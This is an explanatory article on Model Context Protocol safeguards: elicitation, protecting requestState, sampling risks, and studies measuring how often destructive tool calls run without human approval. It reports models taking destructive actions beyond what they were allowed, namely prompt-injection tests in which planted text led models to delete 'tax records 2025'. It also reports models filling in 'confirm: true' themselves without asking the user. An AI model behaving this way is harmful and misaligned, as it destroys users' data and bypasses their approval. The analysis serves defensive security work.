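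Enterprises want more labels. A policy engine can block outside communication after an agent has read private data only if it can identify which tools read private data, and none of the four hints records this. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity after finding such gaps in their own production systems.

The two camps partly have different tools in mind. A sandbox works well for a coding agent that edits files on one machine, but it is much less useful for an agent that updates a customer database run by another company.

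## How can a server ask the user a question during a task?

A company that runs an online customer database can't put its customers' agents in a sandbox, but its server can use elicitation to ask the user a question before deleting anything.

### One deletion in two requests

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a duplicate customer, and the model picks record 4471. The client sends a `tools/call` request for `delete_record` with that number, and declares in the same message that it supports elicitation. The server looks up the record and finds 38 invoices attached to it, which the database would delete too. It leaves the record alone for now and returns this:

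```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete Harbour Café (record 4471)? This also deletes 38 invoices. You can't undo this.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
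              "confirmed": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
            },
            "required": ["confirmed"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k3Jx9..."
  }
}
```

The value `input_required` means the call isn't finished. The host turns the elicitation into a form with the server's message and a checkbox. The `requestState` string holds the server's notes about the unfinished call, and the client must keep the string without reading or changing it.

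The first request is now over, so no connection has to stay open while the user thinks. If the user ticks the box and submits the form, the client repeats the call with a new ID, the answer and an exact copy of the `requestState`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_record",
    "arguments": { "id": 4471 },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm": {
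        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirmed": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k3Jx9..."
  }
}
```

The server checks the state and the answer, deletes the record and returns an ordinary result. It has to check both parts of the answer, because `accept` means only that the user submitted the form, while `confirmed` shows whether they ticked the box. A server that checks only for `accept` will delete the record even if the user left the box empty.

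Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* says that servers should not assume the client will ever repeat the call. It also lets a server put several questions in one result, or ask again after a retry. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, points out that nothing in the protocol stops a server from asking forever. The client in the official Python SDK stops after ten rounds by default.

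### Why servers no longer push their questions

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, before July 2026 a server usually sent its question over a long-lived connection and held the paused work in memory. This was awkward for companies that spread requests across many copies of a server, because the user's answer had to reach the copy that held the work. If that copy crashed before the answer arrived, the work was lost.

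Now any copy can finish the job, because the second request carries the original arguments, the answer and the state. But developers have to restructure their code. A function that used to pause halfway and wait for the answer now ends, then runs again from the top when the client retries. If the server emails the account manager before it asks the user about record 4471, the manager may get two emails.

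A server that supports both old and new clients also has to check which revision each client uses. An older client can't receive an `input_required` result, so the user would see an error instead of a question.

### Protecting the server's notes

While the user decides, the client holds the `requestState`. In Körbächer's example, the state is plain text recording that the server is at step 1 of deleting files a, b and c. A malicious client changes this to step 2 and replaces the three files with a system file. The server resumes at step 2, assumes the user has consented and deletes the system file. Encoding the state in Base64, a common way of representing data as text, does not prevent this because anyone can decode the state, change it and encode it again.

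The specification therefore requires servers to treat the returned state as input that an attacker may control. If the state affects authorization, access to resources or what the server does next, the server MUST protect it against changes and reject it if verification fails. A common method is to attach a code computed from the state and a key that only the server has. If someone changes the state, the code no longer matches. The code doesn't hide the contents, so state that contains sensitive data also needs encryption.

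A client could also **replay** a valid state by sending it again unchanged. For example, it could take the state from a confirmed deletion of a test record and attach it to a call that deletes record 4471. To prevent this, servers SHOULD include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the protected state, and check all three when the client returns it.

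Even then, the same user's client could repeat the request before the state expires. A second deletion of record 4471 would do nothing, but a second `issue_refund` call could pay the customer twice. To prevent this, the server has to keep its own record of the states it has already used.

The Python kit handles much of this for developers. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation page *Multi-round-trip requests*, the kit's standard server class encrypts the state and ties it to the tool, the arguments and a ten-minute window for each round. It also ties the state to the user if the kit has verified who the user is. The low-level server class leaves the state unprotected unless the developer adds protection.

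The kit's built-in way of asking also ties each answer to the exact wording of the question. If a new invoice arrives while the user is deciding, the message changes from 38 invoices to 39 and the server asks again, which seems right for a deletion. But if the message includes an exchange rate that changes every second, no answer will match, and the server will keep asking until the client gives up. The documentation therefore advises developers to build questions only from the tool's arguments. Taken strictly, this advice would also exclude the invoice count, the most useful part of the question.

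### Forms and web pages

In **form mode**, the user answers inside the host. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* limits forms to simple fields: text, numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list. The server can require a valid email address or a number within a range, but it can't nest one group of fields inside another. These limits keep forms simple enough for any host to display.

Hosts that support default values SHOULD fill them in, so a confirmation box should start unticked, as in the example above. If the default were true, someone who clicked "Submit" without reading would confirm the deletion.

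Servers MUST NOT use a form to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, because the host receives everything the user types and might log it or pass it to the model. Servers may request names and email addresses. A dishonest server can break this rule, so users have reason to be suspicious of any form that requests a password.

In **URL mode**, the server sends the address of a web page where the user enters the information. Barbettini and Dawson proposed this mode to handle credentials, payments and access to other companies' services without exposing sensitive data to the client. For instance, if the database company needs a card number, the user can enter it on the company's payment page.

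Because the address could lead anywhere, a client MUST show the full address and get the user's explicit consent before opening it. Until the user agrees, the client MUST NOT fetch the page or any information about it, since doing so might reveal that the user is active or trigger something on the page. The client MUST also open the page in a way that prevents the client and the model from reading the page or what the user types there. On an iPhone, for example, an app can do this with one of Apple's built-in browser views but not with another.

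Clients SHOULD also highlight the domain, because an address such as `bank.example.attacker.example` belongs to the attacker, not the bank. Servers MUST NOT put personal information in the address or send a link that opens a protected account without a login, since anyone who obtained the link could use it.

### Accept, decline and cancel

The client reports one of three actions:

- **Accept:** the user agreed and, in form mode, submitted the form.
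- **Decline:** the user explicitly refused, for example by clicking "No".
- **Cancel:** the user closed the question without choosing, or the browser failed to load.

For record 4471, decline and cancel both mean the server should delete nothing, but it might respond to them differently. After a decline, it could offer to archive the customer instead. After a cancel, it could ask again later, since the user may have closed the window by accident.

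In URL mode, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page. They may close it without entering anything. The client receives no information about what happened there, so it repeats the call and the server checks whether the user has finished. If they haven't, the server can return another `input_required` result. If a server treated `accept` as proof of payment, anyone who opened the payment page could get the product without paying.

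Until July 2026, a server could send the client a message when the user finished on the page. The Model Context Protocol maintainers removed this message because the client now learns the outcome by retrying. The Agent Client Protocol (2026), which connects coding agents to code editors, has the same two modes but keeps an optional completion message.

### What clients and servers must do

A client that supports elicitation MUST:

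- make clear which server is asking;
- provide clear ways to decline and cancel;
- let the user review and change the answers in a form before sending them;
- show where a link leads and get consent before opening it.

A server that uses elicitation MUST:

- bind each question to the client and the user it is meant for;
- handle a decline, a cancellation or a failure by the client;
- use URL mode when it needs a secret;
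- verify that the person who opens a link is the user it was meant for.

These duties are stricter than the rule that hosts SHOULD show approval prompts, which is only a recommendation. But hosts don't have to support elicitation, and the protocol lets them design the dialog. Naming the server matters most when a user has several connected, because otherwise one server could imitate another and collect an answer meant for the other.

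The identity check on links prevents one user from getting into another user's account. Suppose Alice and Bob both use an honest server that can connect to their online calendars. Alice starts connecting a calendar and receives a link, but sends it to Bob instead of opening it. Bob thinks he is connecting his own calendar, so he signs in and approves access. If the server assumes that the person who finished the process also started it, it will store the access to Bob's calendar under Alice's name, and she can then use the server to reach it.

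To prevent this, the link can lead first to a page on the server's own site, which checks who is logged in on that browser. Alice started the process but Bob opened the link, so the server stops before Bob reaches the calendar company's sign-in page. Asking people to type their email address isn't enough, because anyone can type someone else's.

### The server's question and the host's prompt

The host could also have shown an approval prompt before sending the call to delete record 4471. The two dialogs give the user different information:

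| | Host's approval prompt | Server's elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| When the user sees it | Before the call leaves the host | After the call reaches the server |
| What it can show | The tool's name and the number 4471 | The customer's name and the 38 invoices |
| Who writes the question | The host's developer | The server's developer |
| What a dishonest server can do | Give the tool a harmless name | Skip the question or lie in it |

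A user who sees only "`delete_record`, id: 4471" can't easily tell whether the record is the duplicate or the company's largest customer. The server's question makes this clear and could help the user notice that the model picked the wrong record.

The user has to rely on the server's description of what will happen. A careless developer may write a vague question such as "Continue?", and a malicious one may write a false one such as "Refresh the customer list?". Even if the developer is careful and honest, the question can include misleading text. If customers can edit their own names in the database, an attacker could rename a record "TEST, safe to delete", and those words would then appear in the server's question. A host can reduce this risk by showing the tool's real name and arguments next to the server's message.

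Using both dialogs gives better protection, but the user has to answer two questions about one deletion because the server can't detect whether the host has already shown its dialog.

### When `confirm: true` isn't a human answer

Some developers add a `confirm` argument to the tool instead of using elicitation. The tool refuses to run unless `confirm` is true, and its refusal tells the model how to try again. The second call then contains:

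```json
"arguments": { "id": 4471, "confirm": true }
```

A tool's `confirm` argument resembles the `confirmed: true` in the elicitation answer, but the model writes the argument, whereas the host supplies the elicitation answer. The model might check with the user before setting `confirm` to true, or it might set it without asking. Yao and colleagues tested a server with this kind of argument on five hosts that ran its tools without an approval prompt. When they asked the agent to delete a note, the model set `confirm` to true itself in all five. Models also did this for deletions that only an attacker had requested, in text planted where the model would read it.

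A confirmation code that the server returns to the model has the same weakness, since the model can copy the code into its next call. The extra step may still give the model a chance to notice its own mistake, but Yao and colleagues don't count it as confirmation because a person doesn't make the decision.

An elicitation answer doesn't prove that a person made the decision. The Python kit's documentation includes a sample client function that accepts every question with a fixed answer, without showing the question to anyone. This is useful for testing a server, but the server receives the same kind of message as it would from a real user. Protecting `requestState` doesn't help, because the client writes the answer separately.

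For a high-stakes action, the server can send the user to an approval page on its own site and require them to log in. The decision then reaches the server without passing through the host. This can still fail if the agent can operate the user's browser, because it might click the approval button itself.

### When the host can't ask

Since July 2026, a client must declare its support for elicitation with every request, and the server must not assume that earlier declarations still apply. A host could therefore declare support while the user is at the keyboard and omit the declaration during an overnight run.

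If the client hasn't declared support for elicitation, the server MUST NOT send an elicitation request and has to decide what to do about record 4471 without asking the user. According to Yao and colleagues, the specification has no rule on whether the server should then proceed or refuse. However, in the proposal that removed MCP's opening handshake, the Model Context Protocol maintainers require a server to return an error if it needs a capability that the client hasn't declared. The server's developer still decides whether confirmation is needed. A developer who considers it optional can let the deletion go ahead or accept `confirm: true` instead, and most of the servers that Yao and colleagues found using elicitation do one or the other.

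The best argument for proceeding is that the host may already have asked the user. Refusing would then block a deletion the user had approved, and it would make the tool useless in every host without elicitation. One server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default. Its developers reason that clients guard destructive calls themselves, but the previous section showed that many hosts don't.

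Körbächer recommends a clean refusal when a destructive tool depends on elicitation and the client can't complete it. That seems the better default for a deletion like this one, because the user can still delete the customer by hand on the company's website, but it may be impossible to restore the 38 invoices. Yao and colleagues suggest that a server could also return a preview of what it would delete, without deleting anything. This helps only if a person has to take the next step. If the model can complete the deletion with a second call, the preview provides no more protection than a `confirm` argument.

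They also propose letting a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server would then have to refuse only when neither it nor the host can ask the user. The server could not verify the host's declaration, but it can't verify an elicitation answer either.

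## What became of human review when servers borrow the host's model?

Sometimes a server needs a judgement from a language model rather than an answer from the user. For example, a file server might need to work out which of two drafts of a letter is later. If its developer had an account with a model provider, the server could send the drafts there. With sampling, the server can use the host's model instead, so the developer needs no account or API key (the secret code a provider uses to identify whom to bill).

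Under the July 2026 revision, the request reaches the client the same way as an elicitation, inside an `input_required` result:

```json
"inputRequests": {
  "compare": {
    "method": "sampling/createMessage",
    "params": {
      "messages": [
        {
          "role": "user",
          "content": {
            "type": "text",
            "text": "Which of these two drafts is later? ..."
          }
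        }
      ],
      "maxTokens": 100
    }
  }
}
```

The `maxTokens` field caps the answer's length in tokens, which are short pieces of text. The server can suggest a model, but the client chooses one and attaches the model's answer when it repeats the call.

### Two chances to step in

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes review at two points. Before the model runs, the user can read the server's prompt and edit or refuse it. After the model answers, the user can do the same with the answer before the server receives it. With the two drafts, the user might delete a private address from the prompt, or shorten an answer that quotes too much of the letter.

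Under the November 2025 revision, the client was supposed to return an error to the server if the user refused. Now the client can choose not to repeat the call, because the server isn't waiting. The client may therefore never report the refusal to the server, whereas it does report when a user declines an elicitation.

The server receives the answer, the name of the model and, if known, the reason the model stopped, but not the conversation. By default, the client adds no background to the prompt, but a server can use the `includeContext` field to request material from itself (`thisServer`) or from every connected server (`allServers`). The client may ignore this request, or change the server's instructions to the model, without telling the server. The maintainers began discouraging both `includeContext` values in November 2025 and formally deprecated them in July 2026.

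These are the main duties on the sampling page:

| Duty | Who | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a human in the loop who can deny requests | Not specified | SHOULD |
| Make requests easy to review, let users view and edit prompts, and present responses before delivery | Applications | SHOULD |
| Implement approval controls and rate limits | Clients | SHOULD |
| Validate message content | Both sides | SHOULD |
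| Declare support for sampling | Clients | MUST |
| Respect `maxTokens` | Clients | MUST |
| Handle sensitive data "appropriately" | Both sides | MUST |

None of the MUSTs requires a host to show the user anything. The one about sensitive data comes closest, but a developer could interpret "appropriately" in almost any way.

The November 2025 overview page is stricter. According to Model Context Protocol, "Users must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests" and should control the prompt and what results the server can see. The "must" is lowercase, as in the overview's sentence about consent to tool calls, so it lacks the defined force of a MUST. A developer who read only the overview would probably build a stricter host than one who read only the sampling page.

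The overview drafted for July 2026 omits the entire passage on sampling, including the stronger sentence, so there is no longer a conflict with the weaker sentence on the sampling page. That weaker sentence has been there since Model Context Protocol first published the page in 2024.

### What the review was meant to catch

**A server can hide instructions in the prompt.** Sampling messages have only two roles, "user" and "assistant", so the server's text reaches the model labelled as if the user or the model had written it. A malicious server could add an instruction the user never gave, or invent an earlier answer in which the model agreed to something. A user who reads the prompt can catch this if the host shows all of it.

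**A server can spend the user's quota.** The host's model usually runs on an allowance that the user or the user's employer pays for, and a server could use that allowance for work unrelated to the user's task. Reading the prompt is a weak defence because a request for a long essay looks no more dangerous than a request for one word. The client must respect `maxTokens`, but the server sets it. A rate limit would work better, though the protocol only recommends one (SHOULD).

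The July 2026 revision narrows this risk. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* ties sampling, like elicitation, to a call from the client, so a server that no client has called can't start using the model.

**A server can extract details of the user's conversation.** It could ask the model to summarise what the user has been working on and set `includeContext` to `allServers`. If the host complies, the answer might include customer details from the database server. Reviewing the answer matters most here, because it is the user's last chance to keep those details from the server that asked. But a host that adds no context gives better protection than a tired user's review, because the model can then disclose only what the server sent.

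Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes similar dangers: draining computing quotas, hijacking conversations and triggering hidden tool calls. It blames an implicit trust model and a lack of strong built-in controls. Unit 42 withheld the name of the AI assistant involved because other assistants that support sampling might have the same weakness. Its findings are good evidence that the risks are real, but they don't show how many products were affected.

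### When sampling requests gained tools

In November 2025, the maintainers let servers include tools in a sampling request. The model can then answer with a tool call, and the server runs the tool and sends the result back in another sampling request. In the specification's example, a server asks about the weather in Paris and London:

1. The user approves the server's request, and the model answers with two calls to `get_weather`.
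2. The user approves those calls, and the server runs them.
3. The server sends a second request with the results, and the user approves it.
4. The model writes a summary, and the user approves that before the server receives it.

One question about the weather therefore needs four approvals. Each further round of tool calls would add two, so a task with five rounds of model output would need ten. Few people would put up with this, so a host developer who wanted people to use the feature would have a strong reason to skip some of the reviews.

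Longer loops also use up the quota faster than the number of rounds suggests. Each new request repeats the earlier messages, so the model processes them again. If every round adds 500 tokens, the model processes 27,500 tokens over ten rounds, although the final prompt is only 5,000 tokens long.

Tool use also creates a way around the host's ordinary approval prompt. According to the July 2026 page, the tools in a sampling request don't have to appear in the server's published tool list. The host may therefore have no hints for them, and a company's rules about named tools may not cover them.

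Suppose the user approves a call to `tidy_folder`. The server then sends the host's model a sampling request that includes a `delete_file` tool, the model calls that tool on some files, and the server deletes them. The host never sends a `tools/call` request for `delete_file`, so a host that prompts only for those requests won't ask the user about the deletion. The user's only chance to stop it is the review of the model's tool calls, which the specification recommends (SHOULD) but doesn't require.

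This gives a malicious server little new power over files, because it could already delete anything within its reach once the user approved `tidy_folder`. The added danger comes from honest servers, where a confused model, or one that has read an attacker's text in a draft, can now choose which files to delete inside a call the user has already approved.

The specification lets hosts avoid this. A client has to declare support for tools in sampling separately, and a server MUST NOT include tools without that declaration. A host can therefore run a server's plain prompts and rule out those that include tools. Both sides SHOULD also limit the number of rounds of tool use.

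### How many hosts offered it?

Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, reports that few clients support sampling, even though it has been part of the protocol since November 2024. He gives no count but refers to the official list of clients, Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, which relies on community contributions. That page lists Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, and AIQL TUUI, a desktop chat application, among others, as supporting sampling.

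VS Code also supports sampling, according to *MCP Clients*, an unofficial comparison on modelcontextprotocol.info based on vendors' own documentation. In *MCP Sampling Support*, a request on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user complained that Cursor lacked sampling when GitHub Copilot in VS Code already had it.

There is much less evidence about the reviews themselves. The official list has a single badge for sampling, which a host can carry whether it shows the user the prompt, the answer, both or neither. The badge shows server developers that a host can run a prompt, but not how often a person reads one. AIQL TUUI advertises that users can modify sampling parameters, but a user can change a length limit without reading what the server has written.

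### Why the maintainers deprecated it

Van Gent's proposal, SEP-2577 (April 2026), gives three reasons for retiring sampling: it is complex to implement, few clients have adopted it, and servers can call a model provider directly. Van Gent lists human approval as one source of the complexity, along with model choice, security and the tool loop, so the review that was supposed to make sampling safe was part of what kept hosts from offering it.

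He also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features in the proposal, because attackers can use it for prompt injection and to steal data. He considered turning the features into optional extensions but judged that adapting existing software would be complex and error-prone. He rejected removing them immediately because some people still use them.

Sampling can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's register, *Deprecated Features*. The core maintainers may decide to wait longer. Removal will also need a separate proposal, according to the announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

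During this period, the maintainers describe sampling as fully functional, but this is true only with qualifications. Older servers push the sampling request to the client, which the July 2026 revision no longer allows. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page for users of the Python kit, explains that the old function still works on connections that use earlier revisions. On connections that use the new revision, it issues a warning and then fails, but a developer can still send the same request inside an `input_required` result.

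However, the same page tells developers to use that newer form "instead" of the old function. A developer who follows this advice will rebuild a feature that the maintainers intend to remove. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the equivalent page for the TypeScript kit, and its *Sampling and roots*, another page for the Python kit, give the same advice as the specification, which is to call the provider from the server with your own API key.

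### What users gain and lose

When a host stops supporting sampling, a server can no longer use it to use up the host's quota or query the host's model about other servers' data. The host won't run the request, so no reviewer has to notice the attack. But a malicious server can still put instructions in its tool descriptions and results, which the model reads.

Hosts that already support sampling may continue to do so for another year or more. Van Gent recommends that they keep declaring support during the deprecation period so that existing servers don't break. A host developer who would rather end support now can stop declaring it, but that would break those servers.

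In the example of the two drafts, a careful host using sampling would show the user the prompt and run it on a model the user had chosen. If the server calls a provider directly, both drafts go to a company that the server's developer chose, and no MCP message records this. The user approves a call to `compare_drafts` and sees the result, but not the prompt. Van Gent's claim that the deprecation introduces no new security concerns seems right about the protocol, but the user may well have a new concern about which company received the letter.

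The tool's label may also become wrong. A developer could reasonably have marked `compare_drafts` as closed-world (`openWorldHint: false`) while it used only local files and the host's model. That label is hard to defend once the tool sends those files to an outside provider, but the developer may not think to change it.

Direct calls also make a local server harder to confine. With sampling, a server in a sandbox without network access could still use a model, because its request went through the host. A server that calls a provider directly needs a network connection, which a malicious server could also use to send data out. The host can reduce this risk by restricting the connection to the provider's address, but the provider still receives whatever the server sends.

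Someone also has to pay the provider. A company that hosts a server can add the cost to its prices. The author of a free server that runs on users' own computers is more likely to ask each user for an API key. The server could then spend the user's money without any review, so the quota problem may get worse for these users. A separate key with a low spending limit would keep the losses small.

Not many people will notice the missing review, because few hosts supported sampling, and showing the prompts was only a SHOULD, so even those hosts might not have done it. Sampling also never stopped a server from calling a provider directly. An honest developer can restore part of the protection by using an elicitation to name the provider and ask permission before sending the drafts. The user would then see the server's description of what it plans to send, but not the prompt itself.

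## How often does a destructive call run with nobody asked?

An elicitation protects the user only if the host relays it, and many hosts don't. One database server in the official MCP registry has a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool uses elicitation to ask the user first, but goes ahead without asking if the host doesn't support elicitation. By default, Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel neither relay elicitations nor prompt before MCP calls. With those defaults, a model could delete the database without a person's approval.

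Yao and colleagues describe this case in their preprint and measure how common such gaps are. They read the source code of servers and hosts separately, then worked out what would happen if each host called each server's destructive tools.

### What servers do before a destructive call

The researchers took the 200 most-starred of the registry's public Python, TypeScript and JavaScript projects on GitHub, and 800 others at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in these projects and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for instance because a tool's name contained "delete". The researchers read a sample of 366 flagged tools more closely, and 269 were destructive in the broad sense, which includes sending messages and moving money.

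They sorted these tools into five tiers by what the server does before the tool acts:

| Tier | Server's default behaviour | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No confirmation and no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | A destructive label, but no confirmation | 20% |
| T2 | Without a person's answer, the model can supply the confirmation itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
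| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

T0 and T1 together make up an estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between them is much less certain, since the interval for T0 alone is 43% to 88%.

These estimates include a large correction because the flagging program missed most destructive tools. A full list of the tools in 40 of the 1,000 projects included 319 destructive ones, and the program had flagged only 54 of them. None of the missed tools was in T3 or T4. The combined T0 and T1 share stays between 87% and 91% when any one of the 40 projects is left out, so the 90% estimate doesn't depend on a single unusual project.

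Two language models from different companies labelled each tool independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the tier of 58 tools, and on whether a tool was destructive in 51 of the 56 cases they were sure about. In the other five, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The study therefore probably counts somewhat too many tools as destructive, but its tiers seem reliable.

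Only 36 of the 1,000 projects mention elicitation, and the researchers read all 36. They found 168 tools, in 19 projects, that use elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question to the user, 100 of these tools accept a confirmation from the model instead, 30 go ahead without one, and 38 refuse, so 130 of the 168 can run without a person's answer. A few developers' choices strongly affect these figures, but 13 of the 19 projects have at least one such tool.

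Harness' *Approvals and safety*, which describes a server for managing software pipelines, opens by stating that every write tool asks for approval. But on hosts that don't support elicitation, the tools for creating, updating and executing run without a dialog, and only the delete tool refuses. Refusing to delete is sensible, but executing the wrong pipeline could presumably do as much damage. An administrator can also turn off confirmation for every operation, including deletion.

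The database company Couchbase lets whoever installs its server choose which tools need confirmation. According to Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* (2026), the list is empty by default, so the server initially requests no confirmation. If the user adds `delete_document_by_id`, it will still run unconfirmed on a host without elicitation. Even on a host with elicitation, the model can delete the same document through the server's general query tool, and the server will request confirmation only if that tool is also on the list.

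MainWP, which makes software for managing many WordPress sites, has its server return a preview and a one-time token to the model. The model must send the token back within five minutes to delete anything. The token works only for the previewed operation, so the model can't preview one deletion and carry out another. But the model could send the token back without asking the user, which puts this design in T2. MainWP's *Safety & Permissions* acknowledges that a flawed client could report that the user confirmed when they hadn't. For people who don't trust their client, MainWP offers a safe mode in which the server blocks all destructive calls.

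### What hosts do by default

Because so few servers request confirmation, the user mostly depends on the host's approval prompt. But 32 of the 41 open-source hosts in the study have no approval step by default. These are 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 SDKs. An AI coding agent traced each host's code, and a second agent from another company checked 20 of them and agreed with the first on every one.

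Only six of those 32 hosts show elicitation requests to the user by default. On the other 26, a server that proceeds when it can't request approval will run its destructive tools without it.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covers a much larger group of applications, all found on GitHub, that call MCP servers and have at least ten stars. The researchers used a language model to classify each application's code. Of the 1,714 applications for which they had an answer about user approval, 638 (37.2%) had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it.

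That is close to the result for the 25 popular applications, of which eight (32%) have such a step by default, but the two studies counted different things. Majeed and colleagues counted an approval step if it existed in the code, whereas Yao and colleagues counted it only if an ordinary call in a new installation would trigger it. Majeed and colleagues cite the chat application 5ire as one that requires approval before each call, but Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. Both could be right if the approval step is off in a new installation, or if the code changed between the two studies.

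The share of the 1,714 applications that prompt in a new installation is probably below 37.2%, because that figure counts every approval step in the code, not only those that are on by default. Nearly a third of the applications are developer tools or infrastructure, where a prompt may be less useful than in an assistant for end users.

Many more of the applications (77.2%) let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance. This control can keep `delete_file` away from the model, but once the user enables the tool, the control doesn't help them catch a call with the wrong path. One application in five had neither this control nor an approval step.

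Users can also switch off an approval prompt that is on by default. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic approval raised the success rate of attacks on coding agents from 29.2% to 95.6%.

### Does a planted instruction get through?

Yao and colleagues checked their reading of the code by running seven hosts against a small test server that stored notes. When the server's only safeguard was a label marking the delete tool as destructive, the coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted a note at the user's request without showing an approval prompt.

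They then tested prompt injection on the four SDKs. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft". The returned list also contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025". The researchers wrote this instruction in four ways, including as a message from the account's owner and as an error that the agent had to clear before it could continue. They ran each version five times on each SDK under three conditions, which differed in the server's safeguard or in the planted text, for a total of 240 runs per model.

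| Model | Runs in which it tried to delete the tax records | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 240 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 154 | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 119 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of their 960 runs, and the fifth never tried. The choice of SDK made little difference, with 105 to 126 successful attacks in the 240 runs on each. The models were all low-cost, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often a leading model would obey the instruction.

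The runs show how little the SDKs' defaults protect the user once a model has followed the planted text. When the server had only a destructive label, all 180 attempts to delete the tax records succeeded. In the other two conditions, the tool also required `confirm: true`. This stopped 42 of 169 attempts when the planted text didn't mention the argument, but only three of 175 when the text included an instruction to set it. An attacker who has read the tool's documentation can get past this safeguard almost every time.

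Even DeepSeek's model, which ignored the planted instruction, usually set `confirm` to true without consulting the user again. In 135 of its 160 runs with this argument, it did so on its first call to delete the old draft, before the server had asked for confirmation. No harm resulted, because the user had requested that deletion.

### Why the result follows the list of hosts

The study combined its two halves by pairing each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. If the host prompts for the tool, the pair counted as approved by a person. Otherwise, the result depended on whether the server asks, refuses or proceeds. Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs had no approval step, compared with 74.9% across all 41 hosts.

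Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) don't prompt. In about 3.3% of all pairs, the server asks the user or refuses to act. Subtracting this from 64% gives the 60.7% figure for applications. Servers make so little difference that the result depends almost entirely on how many applications on the list have a prompt.

The researchers also classified seven closed-source products, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, from their documentation. Adding them lowered the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%. If none of the seven ever let a destructive call run without some approval step, the share would have fallen to 47.4%, because the same unapproved pairs would be spread over 32 applications instead of 25. So the added products must have contributed almost no unapproved pairs.

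The researchers chose popular applications instead of drawing a random sample, and they counted each one equally, however many people use it. A tool that nobody calls can also count as much as one that people use every day. The 60.7% therefore doesn't measure the chance that a user's next destructive call will run without approval. If most people use the applications that prompt for approval, the share of unapproved calls could be far lower.

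Defaults can also differ from people's actual settings. A company may have added an approval step, or a user may have chosen "always allow". The study records whether an approval step exists, so a prompt that the user clicks through without reading counts as approval.

### Three ways to close the gap

Yao and colleagues calculated how the results would change under three policies. The table shows the shares for the 25 applications. The last column covers only tools that the program flagged but that were not destructive. The refusals include cases where the host had already prompted the user.

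| Policy | Destructive, no approval | Destructive, server refuses | Harmless but flagged, user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitations | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label says the tool is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server refuses if it can't ask | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

**Relaying elicitations** to the user would help surprisingly little, because most destructive tools never send any. Five of the 16 applications without a prompt already relay them, so the policy would change only the other 11.

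**Prompting unless a label marks the tool as safe** would help most, because an unlabelled `delete_file` would trigger a prompt. Every host would have the same default, so the share of destructive calls that run without approval would be 5.4% both for applications and for all 41 hosts. Counting the tools that the program missed, the share for all hosts would be at least 10.6%.

Needless prompts rose from 32.5% to 82.6%, but these figures probably don't include all of them, because they cover only harmless tools that looked dangerous enough for the program to flag.

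**Refusing when the server can't ask** would stop every unapproved call, assuming that every destructive tool either used elicitation or had its own way to reach the user, such as an approval page. But only seven of the 25 applications show elicitation requests by default. On the other 18 (72%), nearly every destructive tool would refuse to run. The overall refusal rate would be 71.0%, slightly below 72% because a few tools have their own approval channel.

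These policies also require different people to act. The second could reach many users if the developers of a few popular applications changed their defaults, whereas the third would require changes to thousands of servers.

### How much of the 5.4% comes from trusting labels?

All of the 5.4% consists of pairs in which the host would skip the prompt because the tool's label suggests it is safe, and the server doesn't ask for approval either. If the host prompted for every call, no destructive call would run without approval.

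Most of the drop from 60.7% comes from prompting when a label is missing, which doesn't require the host to trust anyone. The size of the drop can therefore overstate how reliable labels are. Trusting the reassuring labels only reduces the number of prompts. For harmless tools that look dangerous, it avoids a prompt in about 17% of pairs, but it also skips the prompt in 5.4% of destructive ones. The tradeoff would look better for ordinary look-up tools, which are more likely to have an accurate read-only label.

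The 5.4% describes destructive tools, most of which aren't labelled safe. A host needs a different figure, the share of tools labelled safe that are destructive. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tools are destructive, roughly the proportion in the 40 projects that the researchers checked in full. If 10% of the destructive tools and 40% of the 800 harmless ones are labelled safe, 20 destructive tools and 320 harmless ones have that label. One in 17 of the tools labelled safe would then be destructive.

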